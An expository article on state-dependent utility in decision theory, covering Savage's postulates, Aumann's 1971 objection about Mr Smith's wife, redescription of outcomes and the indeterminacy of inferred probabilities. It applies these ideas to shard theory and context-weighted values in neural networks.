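# State-dependent utility and context-weighted values in AI systems

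## Beliefs, utilities and a network whose values shift with context

Decision theory describes an agent's choices in terms of what it believes, written as probabilities, and what it wants, written as numbers called utilities. In the standard version, an outcome has the same utility whatever else is true of the world when the agent receives it. State-dependent utility theory allows an outcome's utility to vary with the circumstances, as an umbrella is worth more on a wet day than on a dry one.

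A trained neural network can seem to value things differently in different contexts. For example, one that writes and runs software may take great care with the files of a live system and very little with files in a test folder. It might have one utility function that depends on the setting, or it might have no fixed utility function. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced an interview with Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, by raising the broader question of whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimize a coherent utility or be closer to "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

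### States, outcomes, acts and bets

Most of the vocabulary comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by the American statistician Leonard Savage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates Savage's scheme with a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a stroll. The table takes two acts from this example and adds two wagers on the weather.

| Act | No rain | Rain |
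|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | comfortable stroll | comfortable stroll |
| Leave the umbrella at home | very comfortable stroll | miserable wet stroll |
| Bet on no rain | $10 | $0 |
| Bet on rain | $0 | $10 |

Each column is a state, which is a full description of the facts that the agent is uncertain about and does not choose. Two columns are a simplification, since a full description would cover much more than the weather. A set of states is an event. An outcome, which Savage called a "consequence", is what the agent receives. An act assigns an outcome to every state, so each row is an act. A bet is an act with two different outcomes, so a stroll without an umbrella is a bet on dry weather. Savage has the agent rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including some that nobody could carry out, such as an act that yields a miserable wet stroll on a dry day.

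The agent ranks acts by their subjective expected utility:

U(f) = Σ_s p(s) · u(f(s))

Here f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s, p(s) is the agent's own probability for that state, and u is the utility of the outcome. Suppose the walker puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and assigns utilities of 1 to the very comfortable stroll, 0.8 to the comfortable one and 0 to the miserable one. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and taking it has an expected utility of 0.8, so the walker takes it. The walker would leave it at home only if the chance of rain were below 0.2.

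Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring utilities such as 0.8 with lotteries. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of an outcome in between is the chance of the best outcome in a lottery between the best and the worst that the agent finds exactly as good. If the walker is indifferent between a comfortable stroll for certain and an 80% chance of the very comfortable one with a 20% chance of the miserable one, the comfortable stroll has utility 0.8.

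The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, so u is unique only up to its scale and zero point. If we replace u with a·u + b, where a is positive, every expected utility U becomes a·U + b, because the probabilities sum to one. With a = 2 and b = 3, the three strolls have utilities 5, 4.6 and 3, the two acts have expected utilities 4.4 and 4.6, and the walker still takes the umbrella. A utility therefore has no absolute size, and one agent's 0.8 can't be compared with another's.

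### How bets are supposed to reveal beliefs

An observer who cannot look inside the agent can still offer it bets. Take the last two rows of the table and subtract one expected utility from the other:

U(bet on no rain) − U(bet on rain) = [p(no rain) − p(rain)] · [u($10) − u($0)]

The agent would rather have ten dollars than nothing, so the second bracket is positive, and a preference between the bets can only reflect which state the agent thinks more likely. To get an exact number, the observer replaces one of the bets with a draw from tickets numbered 1 to 100 that pays $10 if the ticket is 30 or lower. An agent indifferent between this draw and the bet on rain must give rain a probability of 0.3, since the utilities cancel again. Savage turned this method into a definition, on which an agent holds one event more probable than another if it prefers to stake a good prize on the first.

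The cancelling depends on the prize being equally desirable whether or not it rains, an assumption the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states explicitly in its coin-toss version of the argument. If ten dollars matters more to the walker in the rain, when it would pay for a taxi home, the difference no longer splits into a part for belief and a part for utility, and the bets can no longer be used to infer the belief.

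Even where the assumption holds, the derived numbers may not describe anything in the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that the probabilities and utilities obtained in this way need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that another formula might fit the same preferences and match the agent's psychology better. They still defend the expected-utility reading as the best explanation of the preferences. That is plausible for people, who can also be asked what they believe. The defense is probably weaker for a neural network, because nobody has established in advance that it has separate beliefs and desires for the numbers to describe. Revealed-preference economists avoid the difficulty by using "preference" to mean only choice, while most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice.

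### What shard theory claims

According to LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, Pope and Alex Turner published *The shard theory of human values* on 4 September 2022. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* summarizes the claim that human values are influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. In reinforcement, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts or actions led to it.

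CHAI uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates. The brain then assigns credit by strengthening the thoughts that came before the reward, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, and generalizing them to similar occasions. After enough such events, the person has a "friendship-shard", which pushes them to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby and has little effect otherwise.

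The theory extends to machines. LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of the discussion, defines shards as behaviour-steering computations in neural networks, "biological and artificial". The word is broader than "value". On this theory someone can easily have a doughnut shard, though few people would list doughnuts among their values. A shard also differs from a wish for reward. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an agent trained by reinforcement carries out the computations that reward has strengthened and does not by default try to obtain reward. If rewards and learning both stopped, the agent could go on behaving exactly as before.

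In the fuller version of the theory, shards act through a model of the world. Turner and Pope imagine a baby that has learned to like juice. When the baby sees a pouch of juice, its juice-shard "bids" for plans that the baby expects to end in drinking juice, while other shards bid for other plans. The baby may well turn from the pouch to an interesting adult and back again, which looks irrational if one expects its behaviour to follow a single ranking of outcomes.

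This seems to answer the opening question in favour of no fixed utility function. But Turner has also speculated that a sufficiently reflective agent would notice the conflicts among its shards, and that the shards would then bargain until the agent acted as a coherent maximizer of one utility function. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* reports this idea without endorsing it, and notes that it goes far beyond both the formal theory and the evidence from AI systems. A 2026 post, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, continues the discussion for agents that write out their reasoning.

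### Weights that depend on the context

Turner and Pope set out their theory in words, without mathematics. In the simplest formal version, the network has several internal values v_1, v_2 and so on, each of which assigns a number to every outcome, and a weight w_i(c) on each value that changes with the context c. It picks the option a with the highest total

V(a, c) = Σ_i w_i(c) · E[v_i | a], where E[v_i | a] = Σ_s p(s) · v_i(a(s))

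The context is what the network takes in before it chooses, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and the conversation so far. The state is what the network is still uncertain about. For example, the fact that the files belong to a live system is part of the context, while whether a script will damage them is part of the state.

In an example with invented numbers, v_1 is 1 if the network finishes its task and v_2 is 1 if the files stay intact; otherwise each is 0. A quick script finishes the task with probability 0.9 and leaves the files intact with probability 0.8. Asking a person first finishes the task with probability 0.5, because the person may not answer in time, and always leaves the files intact. The network's probabilities are the same in the test folder and the live system, but its weights differ. In the test folder the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the script scores 0.9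 + 0.4 = 1.3, asking scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the network runs the script. In the live system the weights are 1 and 4, so the script scores 0.9 + 3.2 = 4.1, asking scores 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, and the network asks.

The formula is a reading of shard theory, though it is tidier than the theory strictly supports. Its nearest precedent is *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, which describes each active shard as contributing to the log-probabilities of the actions it favours. The network adds these contributions in its last layer, then exponentiates each total and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. If each contribution equals w_i(c) times the expected value of v_i, the network is most likely to choose the option with the highest total, but no longer certain to. With the numbers above, it would run the script about 57% of the time in the test folder and ask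 first about 60% of the time in the live system.

The theory does not specify how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine. Adding the bids is an assumption, and so is having all the values share a single set of probabilities p. Using the formula also means assuming that the network predicts outcomes and scores them, but some shards may be closer to habits. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* distinguishes an agent that searches for plans with good results from one that has learned the locally sensible action for each situation and does not consider the final outcome. For the second kind of agent, E[v_i | a] would be an observer's summary of its behaviour and would not correspond to any calculation in the network.

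A similar structure comes from psychology. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) models a language-model agent by the probability P(A | C, V) that it takes action A. C is the context, including the agent's long-term memory, and V lists how strongly that context activates each of the ten basic human values in Shalom Schwartz's theory. These activation levels closely resemble w_i(c), but the model has no separate term for the agent's beliefs about uncertain states.

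The context can include the options on offer, so the weights may change depending on which options are compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who attends to speed when comparing cars A and B, to safety when comparing B and C, and to beauty when comparing A and C. The buyer can then prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, and no single utility function can represent this cycle. A trader could charge the buyer for each trip around it. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why such preferences should be transitive. John Broome holds that if the setting changes how an option strikes the agent, a full description of the option should include the setting. Rewriting gated weights as a single utility function follows much the same idea.

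The size of a weight also means little by itself, because each v_i has an arbitrary scale. Multiplying v_2 by ten and dividing its weight by ten in every context leaves every choice unchanged. If the network always takes the top option, multiplying all the weights within a single context by the same positive number also leaves every choice unchanged. Neither rescaling affects the factor by which the ratio between two weights changes from one context to another. In the example, the weight on intact files relative to finished tasks rises eightfold from the test folder to the live system, provided that the network's beliefs stay the same.

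An observer who sees only the choices could instead assume that the network uses the test folder's weights in both settings but, in the live system, puts the files' chance of surviving the script below 0.2. It matters which explanation is right, because accurate information about the script would correct a network that is mistaken about the risk but would not change one whose priorities have shifted.

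## 1954 to 1971: Savage's assumption that value does not vary with the state, and Aumann's objection

Savage's theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* is the best-known reason to think that an agent's choices can be used to separate its beliefs from its priorities. Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of acts meets certain conditions, one set of probabilities and a utility for each outcome reproduce the whole ranking. Two of the conditions are supposed to keep the value of an outcome from varying with the state. In January 1971 the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote to Savage with a case in which the value plainly does vary.

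### What the theorem delivers

Savage stated seven conditions, which he called postulates. *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility* (Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen, 2023) sets them all out in modern notation. In the table, preferring one act to another "given an event" means preferring it when the two acts have the same outcomes outside that event.

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
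| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive. |
| P2 | If two acts share the same outcomes outside an event, changing those shared outcomes does not change which act the agent prefers. |
| P3 | The agent ranks outcomes in the same order given any event that matters to it. |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes. |
| P5 | The agent prefers at least one outcome to another. |
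| P6 | If the agent prefers one act to another, one can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting any chosen outcome in one of them, in either act, leaves the preference standing. |
| P7 | If, given an event, the agent prefers every outcome of g to the act f, it does not prefer f to g given that event. The same holds with the preferences reversed. |

An agent's ranking satisfies all seven if and only if there are a probability P and a utility u such that

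f ≽ g exactly when ∫ u(f(s)) dP(s) ≥ ∫ u(g(s)) dP(s)

where ≽ means "at least as good as". The integral is the act's subjective expected utility. It replaces the sum because the postulates can hold only if there are infinitely many states, so the two columns of the umbrella table would become two events with infinitely many states in each. P is unique, and u is unique up to its scale and zero point. Nobody has to supply the agent with probabilities beforehand, since the ranking alone yields them. The uniqueness of P does, however, presuppose a utility that ignores the state.

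People taught the theorem for 65 years before Hartmann (2020) showed, in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, that the other six postulates imply P3. Harju and colleagues then showed that the theorem fails if any of those six is dropped. The redundancy depends on P7, which Savage needed only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. If every act has finitely many, P7 is unnecessary and P3 must be assumed separately. Removing P3 from the full list does not free the theorem from the assumption P3 expresses, because the remaining postulates imply it.

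### The two postulates in symbols

Let xEh be the act that yields x if the event E occurs and whatever the act h yields if it does not. An event is null if the agent does not care what it receives there, so that xEh and yEh are equally good for every x, y and h. P3 says that for every event E that is not null

x ≽ y if and only if xEh ≽ yEh

On the left, x and y stand for constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. Someone who generally prefers sunglasses to an umbrella, but prefers the umbrella given rain, violates P3 if the objects themselves count as outcomes. Savage instead thought of an outcome as a condition of the person, such as being comfortably dry, which can result from carrying an umbrella on a wet day or nothing on a dry one.

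The expected-utility formula satisfies P3 because U(xEh) − U(yEh) = P(E) · [u(x) − u(y)]. P(E) is positive, so multiplying by it can shrink the difference between u(x) and u(y) but can't reverse its sign.

P4 concerns bets. Take any two pairs of prizes, with x better than y and x′ better than y′, and any two events E and F. Then

xEy ≽ xFy if and only if x′Ey′ ≽ x′Fy′

Savage defines the more probable of two events as the one a person would rather bet on. Without P4, this definition could give different answers for large and small prizes. The formula obeys P4 because, as with the bets on the weather, U(xEy) − U(xFy) equals [P(E) − P(F)] · [u(x) − u(y)], and the second bracket is positive whenever x is the better prize.

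With a state-dependent utility u(x, s), each state contributes p(s) · [u(x, s) − u(y, s)] to the advantage of winning x rather than y. P3 fails if this advantage is positive in some non-null event and negative in another. P4 fails if the ratio of the advantages in two events changes with the prizes.

Savage supported P2 and P3 with an informal idea that he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would, so he buys without knowing. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) proved in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that, given P1, P3 is equivalent to a dominance condition. Suppose the states are divided into finitely many events, and one act's outcome is at least as good as another's in every event. The condition says that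 the first act is then at least as good as the second, and that it is better if its outcome is also better in some event that is not null.

The businessman's reasoning supports P2 more directly than P3, though. He asks what he would prefer if he knew who had won, whereas the dominance condition ranks outcomes as constant acts, by his preferences before he knows. The two rankings can differ if the event changes what he wants. Most theorists treat dominance as beyond dispute and P2 as the contentious requirement of rationality. Baccelli and Hartmann point out that the equivalence makes this view debatable, because one can doubt that rationality requires the same ranking of outcomes in every state.

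### Anscombe and Aumann's shorter route

Aumann had himself published an alternative to Savage's theorem in 1963, with the statistician Frank Anscombe. In their framework an act assigns to each state a lottery with known chances, which the agent plays after the state has occurred. According to HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach*, a lottery's utility at first carries an index for the state because of this order of events. The axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern had used for lotteries then give

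V(f) = Σ_s Σ_x f_s(x) · v_s(x)

where f_s(x) is the chance of outcome x in the lottery for state s, and every state has its own function v_s. One further axiom removes the index by making the rankings in all the states match:

if f(s) ≽ g(s) for every state s, then f ≽ g

The comparison f(s) ≽ g(s) is between lotteries that the agent would play in every state, so the ranking within each non-null state must match the overall ranking. Two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in scale and zero point, so each v_s must equal a_s · u + b_s for one common u, with a_s positive unless the state is null. Dividing each a_s by their total gives numbers that sum to one, which Anscombe and Aumann interpreted as the agent's probabilities.

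### Mr Smith's wife

The economist Jacques Drèze first published Aumann's letter in 1987, as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, when he included the correspondence as an appendix to a chapter of his own. In the letter, Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) adds that Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and that his wife wants his opinion of her chances before she consents. She asks a decision theorist to find out his opinion by letting him bet on whether the operation will succeed. But his bets also depend on how much he would value money if she died.

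Baccelli gives Mr Smith definite beliefs and checks whether Savage's method recovers them. A state is a point between 0 and 1, and the probability of an interval is its length. The operation succeeds if the point falls in the lower part of the range and fails otherwise. Outcomes are sums from $0 to $100, and if his wife lives, the utility of $x is x.

Suppose a man's wife survives in the states (0, 1/2] and dies in the states (1/2, 1], and he thinks each outcome has a probability of one half. Without her support he would give up his ambitious projects and become more careful with money, so if she dies his utility from $x is √x. He can bet on her death or on (0, 1/10], which one might read as her recovering within a week.

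| Prize | Bet on (0, 1/10] | Bet on (1/2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × √100 = 5 |
| $9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 |

With $100 at stake he prefers to bet on (0, 1/10], but with $9 at stake he prefers to bet on her death. His preference switches at $25, where 0.1x equals 0.5√x. Savage's definition would make (0, 1/10] both more and less probable than her death, although he gives the two events probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 throughout.

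The husband's preferences violate P4. They satisfy P3, because he prefers more money to less whether she lives or dies. In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, his preferences also violate the matching axiom. He prefers a coin toss for $100, played whatever happens to her, to a certain $40, because the toss is worth (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 to him and the $40 is worth (40 + 6.3)/2 = 23.2. Yet he would rather have the toss if she lives and the $40 if she dies, because that act is worth (50 + 6.3)/2 = 28.2.

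This doesn't seem irrational. He would exchange the coin toss for $50 if his wife lives and for $25 if she dies. P4 forbids him to become more averse to risk when his circumstances change, which no sensible account of rationality does. Before Savage, Bruno de Finetti inferred probabilities from bets, but he could do so only for risk-neutral agents. Savage's theorem allows any attitude to risk, provided that the agent keeps it in every state. Baccelli concludes that P4 is a consistency condition on the method of measurement and that one should be slow to impose it on the person being measured.

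**The ascetic husband.** Success is now the interval (0, 2/3] and failure is (2/3, 1]. If his wife dies, Mr Smith will devote his life to prayer and meditation and will want no worldly goods, so the utility of $x is −x. If she lives, it is x. A sum he receives in either case is worth (2/3)x − (1/3)x = x/3, so overall he prefers more money. But if she dies he prefers less, which violates P3.

His bets still satisfy P4. The advantage of betting on an event E, with prize x if he wins and y if he loses, over receiving y for certain is

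(x − y) · [P(E and she lives) − P(E and she dies)]

The prizes affect only the first factor, so Mr Smith ranks events in the same order at any stakes. But that order does not match his probabilities. The bracket is −1/3 for his wife's death and 0 for an impossible event, so he would rather bet on the impossible event. An observer who applied Savage's definition would conclude that he thinks the impossible event is more likely than her death, even though he gives her death a probability of 1/3.

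Baccelli, who wrote before Hartmann discovered that the other postulates together imply P3, reports that P3 is the only postulate this husband breaks. The husband does satisfy the rest of P1 to P6, so he must also break P7. Suppose two acts pay nothing if his wife lives. One pays $50 if she dies and is worth −50/3 to him, and the other pays $100 if she dies and is worth −100/3. He ranks the $50 act below both a certain $0 and a certain $100, the two outcomes of the $100 act. By P7 he should then not prefer the $50 act to the $100 act, but he does.

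P3 requires more than coherence here too. Baccelli compares it with a rule that a society may prefer one policy to another only if every member does. People accept the converse, that a society should prefer a policy if every member does, but not this rule. Mr Smith's overall preference for money is similarly an average over two futures, and in one of them he doesn't want any.

The ascetic is a stranger example than the cautious husband. If he were free to refuse the money or give it away, he would be indifferent to an offer of more rather than averse to it. Baccelli grants that preferences for less money are hardly urgent for economists, and suggests that this is partly why nobody had reported a case that violates P3 but satisfies P4. Still, the case undermines the custom of calling P3 the "ordinal" and P4 the "cardinal" requirement of state-independence, since those names suggest that an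 agent who satisfies P4 also satisfies P3.

Both husbands violate a postulate, which reveals that their utility depends on the state. But a husband who would enjoy any sum exactly half as much without his wife satisfies every postulate, and an observer would infer a definite but wrong probability from his bets.

### Savage's reply

Savage answered Aumann, as he had already answered similar puzzles in his book, by redescribing the outcomes. Mr Smith stands to receive either $50 with his wife alive or $50 with his wife dead, and these are different outcomes. Savage replaced the set of outcomes X with X × S, the set of all pairs of an outcome and a state, and applied his theory to the pairs.

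The violations then disappear. The cautious husband has a single utility function that depends only on the new outcomes. It equals x for "$x and she has lived" and √x for "$x and she has died". His bets no longer violate P4, because a bet on her survival and a bet on her death no longer offer the same prize.

The reply is somewhat persuasive. If outcomes are conditions of a person, as Savage intended, a sum of money alone does not fully describe the outcome for a man whose wife might die. But Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones. One of the new acts assigns "$50 and the operation has succeeded" to every state, including the states in which the operation fails. With two states and ten sums of money, there are 20 new outcomes and 20 × 20 = 400 acts, of which only 10 × 10 = 100 are possible. With three states, only one act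 in 27 is possible.

Savage's framework contained impossible acts, such as one that yields a miserable wet stroll on a dry day, even before outcomes were redescribed to include the state. Constant acts have long troubled theorists for this reason, and Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, proposed utilities that depend on context to avoid them. The redescription makes Savage's theory depend more heavily on impossible acts, because P3 and P4 both start from the ranking of constant acts, and no constant act is possible once every outcome includes its state. To compare the probabilities of success and failure in Savage's way, the observer would have to offer Mr Smith the same prize on both, which is impossible because a prize such as "$100 and she has lived" cannot be delivered if she dies. *A Note on States and Acts* examines three ways of handling such incoherent acts and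 finds all of them unsatisfactory, because each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

Baccelli's other objection is that the redescription succeeds too easily. Savage offered P3 and P4 as postulates that an agent's preferences might violate. If every outcome includes the state, state-dependent utility becomes impossible by definition, in uncontroversial cases as well as puzzling ones. Insurance economists, for example, routinely let the utility of money depend on a person's health. This causes them no difficulty because they are not trying to infer the person's beliefs. Baccelli accepts the pairs themselves and would use them in another way, but he objects to treating them as the outcomes in a second application of Savage's theory.

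### How finely reason lets us divide outcomes

Redescription has defenders because decision theory needs some of it. The same piece of cake can be a treat or a discourtesy depending on what one leaves for others, and ordinary good manners would count as inconsistent under a theory that ignored this. Broome, who would include the setting in an option's description, faced the question of how much of it to include in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home.

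This is a cycle, but staying at home may look cowardly when the alternative was mountaineering and not when it was visiting Rome. If we count these as two different outcomes, Maurice has a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home rather than Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home rather than mountaineering. But if we may divide outcomes without limit, we can make any set of preferences transitive, and transitivity rules out nothing. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem, and Filipović takes up Broome's warning about it in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*.

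Broome limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This is the best answer to the charge that redescription makes the postulates true by definition. Mr Smith's outcomes meet the condition, since anyone may reasonably prefer $50 with a living wife to $50 with a dead one. The outcomes of a man who wants money more whenever a stranger's coin lands heads do not, unless the coin matters to him for some good reason. Without such a reason, his outcomes are still only sums of money, and P3 and P4 apply to him.

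This limit on which outcomes we may distinguish requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable before anyone can apply the postulates, and an observer cannot get that judgement from the agent's choices. Broome intended this result, because he wanted to show that we cannot accept every coherent set of preferences as rational. Mamou replies that the argument has some force but does not refute moderate Humeanism, the view that we can. The limit also does not solve the problem of impossible acts, because reason allows us to distinguish the widower's $50 from the husband's, and that distinction produces the bets nobody can offer.

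Baccelli and Mongin (2021) make a more general criticism in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*. One of their cases is Amartya Sen's guest, who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Her choices violate the rule that an option chosen from a larger menu should still be chosen from a smaller one that contains it, because she could also have declined when only tea was offered. If we redescribe the options as "tea when only tea is on offer" and "tea when cocaine is on offer too", the rule holds, but only because neither menu now contains the other. Savage's reply preserves P3 and P4 in much the same way, because no outcome can now really occur in two different states, so the real acts provide no comparisons that could test the postulates.

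Baccelli and Mongin accept some redescriptions, judging each by whether the tools of decision theory can develop it into a useful model. Sen's examples pass this test imperfectly. The Allais paradox, in which people give up a lot of expected winnings for certainty in one choice but not in a closely related one, fails it, because models of regret or disappointment either save the axiom or reproduce the choices, but never both. The Ellsberg paradox, which concerns bets with unknown chances, comes closest to passing, which they attribute to a redescription that revises the states as well as the outcomes. By that standard Savage's reply to Aumann looks weak, since it changes only the outcomes and leaves the observer without a usable method.

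Some philosophers would still keep the strategy. According to Mongin and Baccelli's *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), Richard Bradley largely endorses it in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Wolfgang Schwarz would also keep the simple expected-utility rule, let utility attach to whatever the agent cares about, and build models by constraining the utility function. Mongin and Baccelli think this is hopelessly impractical for regret, and Schwarz accepts that a utility defined only over material goods may be more convenient for some purposes. He regrets that the name "decision theory" covers both projects.

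Savage's reply is a good defence of Mr Smith's rationality, and a similar rewriting of the problem can make a network with shifting weights look coherent. But the reply doesn't help us find out what Mr Smith thinks of the operation, because nobody can offer him the bets that would reveal his opinion.

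## 1964 to 1990: Choices fix only the product of probability and utility

An observer who relied on Savage's theorem would misread the husband who enjoys money half as much without his wife. The same problem arises with any agent, because different probabilities with a suitably adjusted utility lead to exactly the same choices. The statistician Herman Rubin made this point in a 1964 lecture. The economist Kenneth Arrow made it in 1974 while writing about insurance, and in 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld illustrated it with bets in dollars and yen.

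### The downhearted husband

In Baccelli's version of the case, the downhearted husband values $x at x if his wife lives and at x/2 if she dies. He thinks the operation is as likely to succeed as to fail.

| Bet | Value to him | Probability inferred from his bets | His own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if the operation succeeds | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| $100 if the operation fails | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

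He satisfies P3, as the cautious husband did, and P4, as the ascetic did. For him, the advantage of a bet that pays x if an event E occurs and y if it does not, over receiving y for certain, is

(x − y) · [P(E and she lives) + ½ · P(E and she dies)]

Unlike the ascetic husband's bracket, this one is never negative, and its values for events that do not overlap add up correctly. Its value for the whole set of states is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Dividing by 3/4 gives a valid probability, with 2/3 for success and 1/3 for failure, which is the one Savage's theorem gives.

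A draw from numbered tickets gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a draw pays $100 with chance r, whatever happens to Mrs Smith. It is worth 75r to him, because $100 is worth 75 on average over the two results of the operation. He finds the draw as good as the bet on success when r is 2/3, and as good as the bet on failure when r is 1/3. An observer who repeated this with other prizes would get the same figures and have no reason to doubt them.

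### The rescaling, line by line

Take any agent with probabilities p(s) and a utility u(x, s), which may or may not depend on the state. Choose a positive number a(s) for each state, and let A = Σ_s p(s) · a(s). Now define new probabilities and a new utility:

q(s) = p(s) · a(s) / A

u*(x, s) = u(x, s) / a(s)

The new probabilities are never negative, and they sum to one because we divided by A. The expected utility of an act f under the new pair is

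U*(f) = Σ_s q(s) · u*(f(s), s)

Substituting the two definitions gives

U*(f) = Σ_s [p(s) · a(s) / A] · [u(f(s), s) / a(s)]

In each state a(s) cancels, and A is the same in every term, so

U*(f) = (1/A) · Σ_s p(s) · u(f(s), s) = U(f) / A

Because A is positive and does not depend on f, U*(f) is at least as large as U*(g) exactly when U(f) is at least as large as U(g). The two pairs therefore rank every act in the same order, including acts that nobody has yet offered the agent.

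We can also add a constant b(s) to the utility of every outcome in state s. This changes every act's expected utility by the same amount, Σ_s q(s) · b(s), because the agent receives b(s) in state s whichever act it chose. An agent might therefore regard one state as far more miserable than another, and its choices would never show the difference if it were a constant like b(s).

The walker with the umbrella put the chance of rain at 0.3 and assigned a utility of 1 to a dry stroll without the umbrella, 0.8 to any stroll with it, and 0 to a wet stroll without it. A second walker puts the chance of rain at 0.5, but multiplies the first walker's utilities by 1.4 on a dry day and by 0.6 on a wet one. For the second walker, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.5 × 1.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0 = 0.7, and taking it is worth 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.8. Both figures equal the first walker's,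 and so would the figures for any other act.

An observer can reach any target probabilities q in this way by setting a(s) = q(s)/p(s), provided that q is positive in the same states as p. Baccelli points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) that if there are finitely many states, each with positive probability, an observer can always describe the agent as thinking them all equally likely.

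Savage's postulates cannot rule this out because they are conditions on the agent's ranking of acts, which the rescaling does not change. An agent that satisfies P3 and P4 under one description therefore satisfies them under all the others. The theorem proves that some state-independent utility fits the choices, but not that this utility is the agent's own. Decision theorists sometimes call this the problem of state-dependent utility without state-dependent preferences.

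### What the choices do fix

Since a(s) cancels, the product p(s) · u(x, s) survives every rescaling, apart from the common factor 1/A. If the observer can compare enough acts, as when prizes vary continuously, the choices fix these products up to one positive multiplier for all the states and a separate constant in each state. The constants drop out when we compare two outcomes in the same state, which leaves

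p(s) · [u(x, s) − u(y, s)]

as the quantity that an observer can recover, up to a common scale. It measures how much the agent gains, viewed in advance, from replacing y with x in state s alone.

For the downhearted husband, replacing $0 with $100 counts twice as much if his wife lives as if she dies. His bets fix only this ratio of 2 to 1. He might think the two outcomes equally likely and value money twice as much if she lives. He would bet the same way if he thought her survival twice as likely as her death and valued money equally in both cases, or if he thought her death twice as likely as her survival and valued money four times as much if she lived.

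If an agent cares what it receives in an event, the product of probability and utility there cannot be zero, so the event must have a positive probability. Baccelli argues that this is the only conclusion about belief that an observer can safely draw from choices, which rules out conclusions such as "the agent thinks E more likely than F". An observer could draw the same conclusion about an agent who violated P3 and P4, so the two postulates don't help identify beliefs.

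Frank Ramsey's method of 1926 started from an event to which the agent gives a probability of one half, and some of his successors have tried to find such an event by observation. They look for an event E such that the agent never minds whether it receives x if E occurs and y otherwise, or the reverse. But an agent who gives E a probability of 1/3 and values every outcome twice as much if E occurs would show the same indifference, since 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. Ramsey himself required E to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent does not care whether E occurs. This comes closer to what the observer needs, but in Baccelli's view the requirement works only if one has already ruled out state-dependent utility on grounds other than choice.

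The cancellation relies on expected utility. Robert Nau and others have held that theories with other decision rules have the same indeterminacy, while Baccelli argues that, under certain assumptions, they are less subject to it. We can see why from an agent who has a set of probability distributions instead of one and values each act at the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. If we rescale every distribution with the same a(s), each has its own total A, so we divide their expected utilities by different amounts. A different distribution may then give the lowest value, and the agent's ranking of acts can change.

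### The devastated husband

In another of Baccelli's examples, a husband would stop caring about anything if his wife died. He too gives the operation a probability of 1/2 of success and 1/2 of failure. If she lives, $x is worth x to him, and if she dies, every sum has the same utility c. A bet that pays $100 if she dies and holding no bet are both worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × c to him. He is indifferent between them at any stakes, so her death is a null event. Savage's theorem gives every null event a probability of zero, so an observer using it would conclude that he is certain the operation will succeed.

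This husband also satisfies all of Savage's postulates. The product p(s) · [u(x, s) − u(y, s)] is zero in every state where his wife dies, and either factor could make it zero. Baccelli calls an event "cognitively null" if the agent gives it no probability, and "conatively null" if the agent is indifferent to what it receives when the event occurs. Savage in effect treats every null event as cognitively null, though the agent's choices are the same in both cases.

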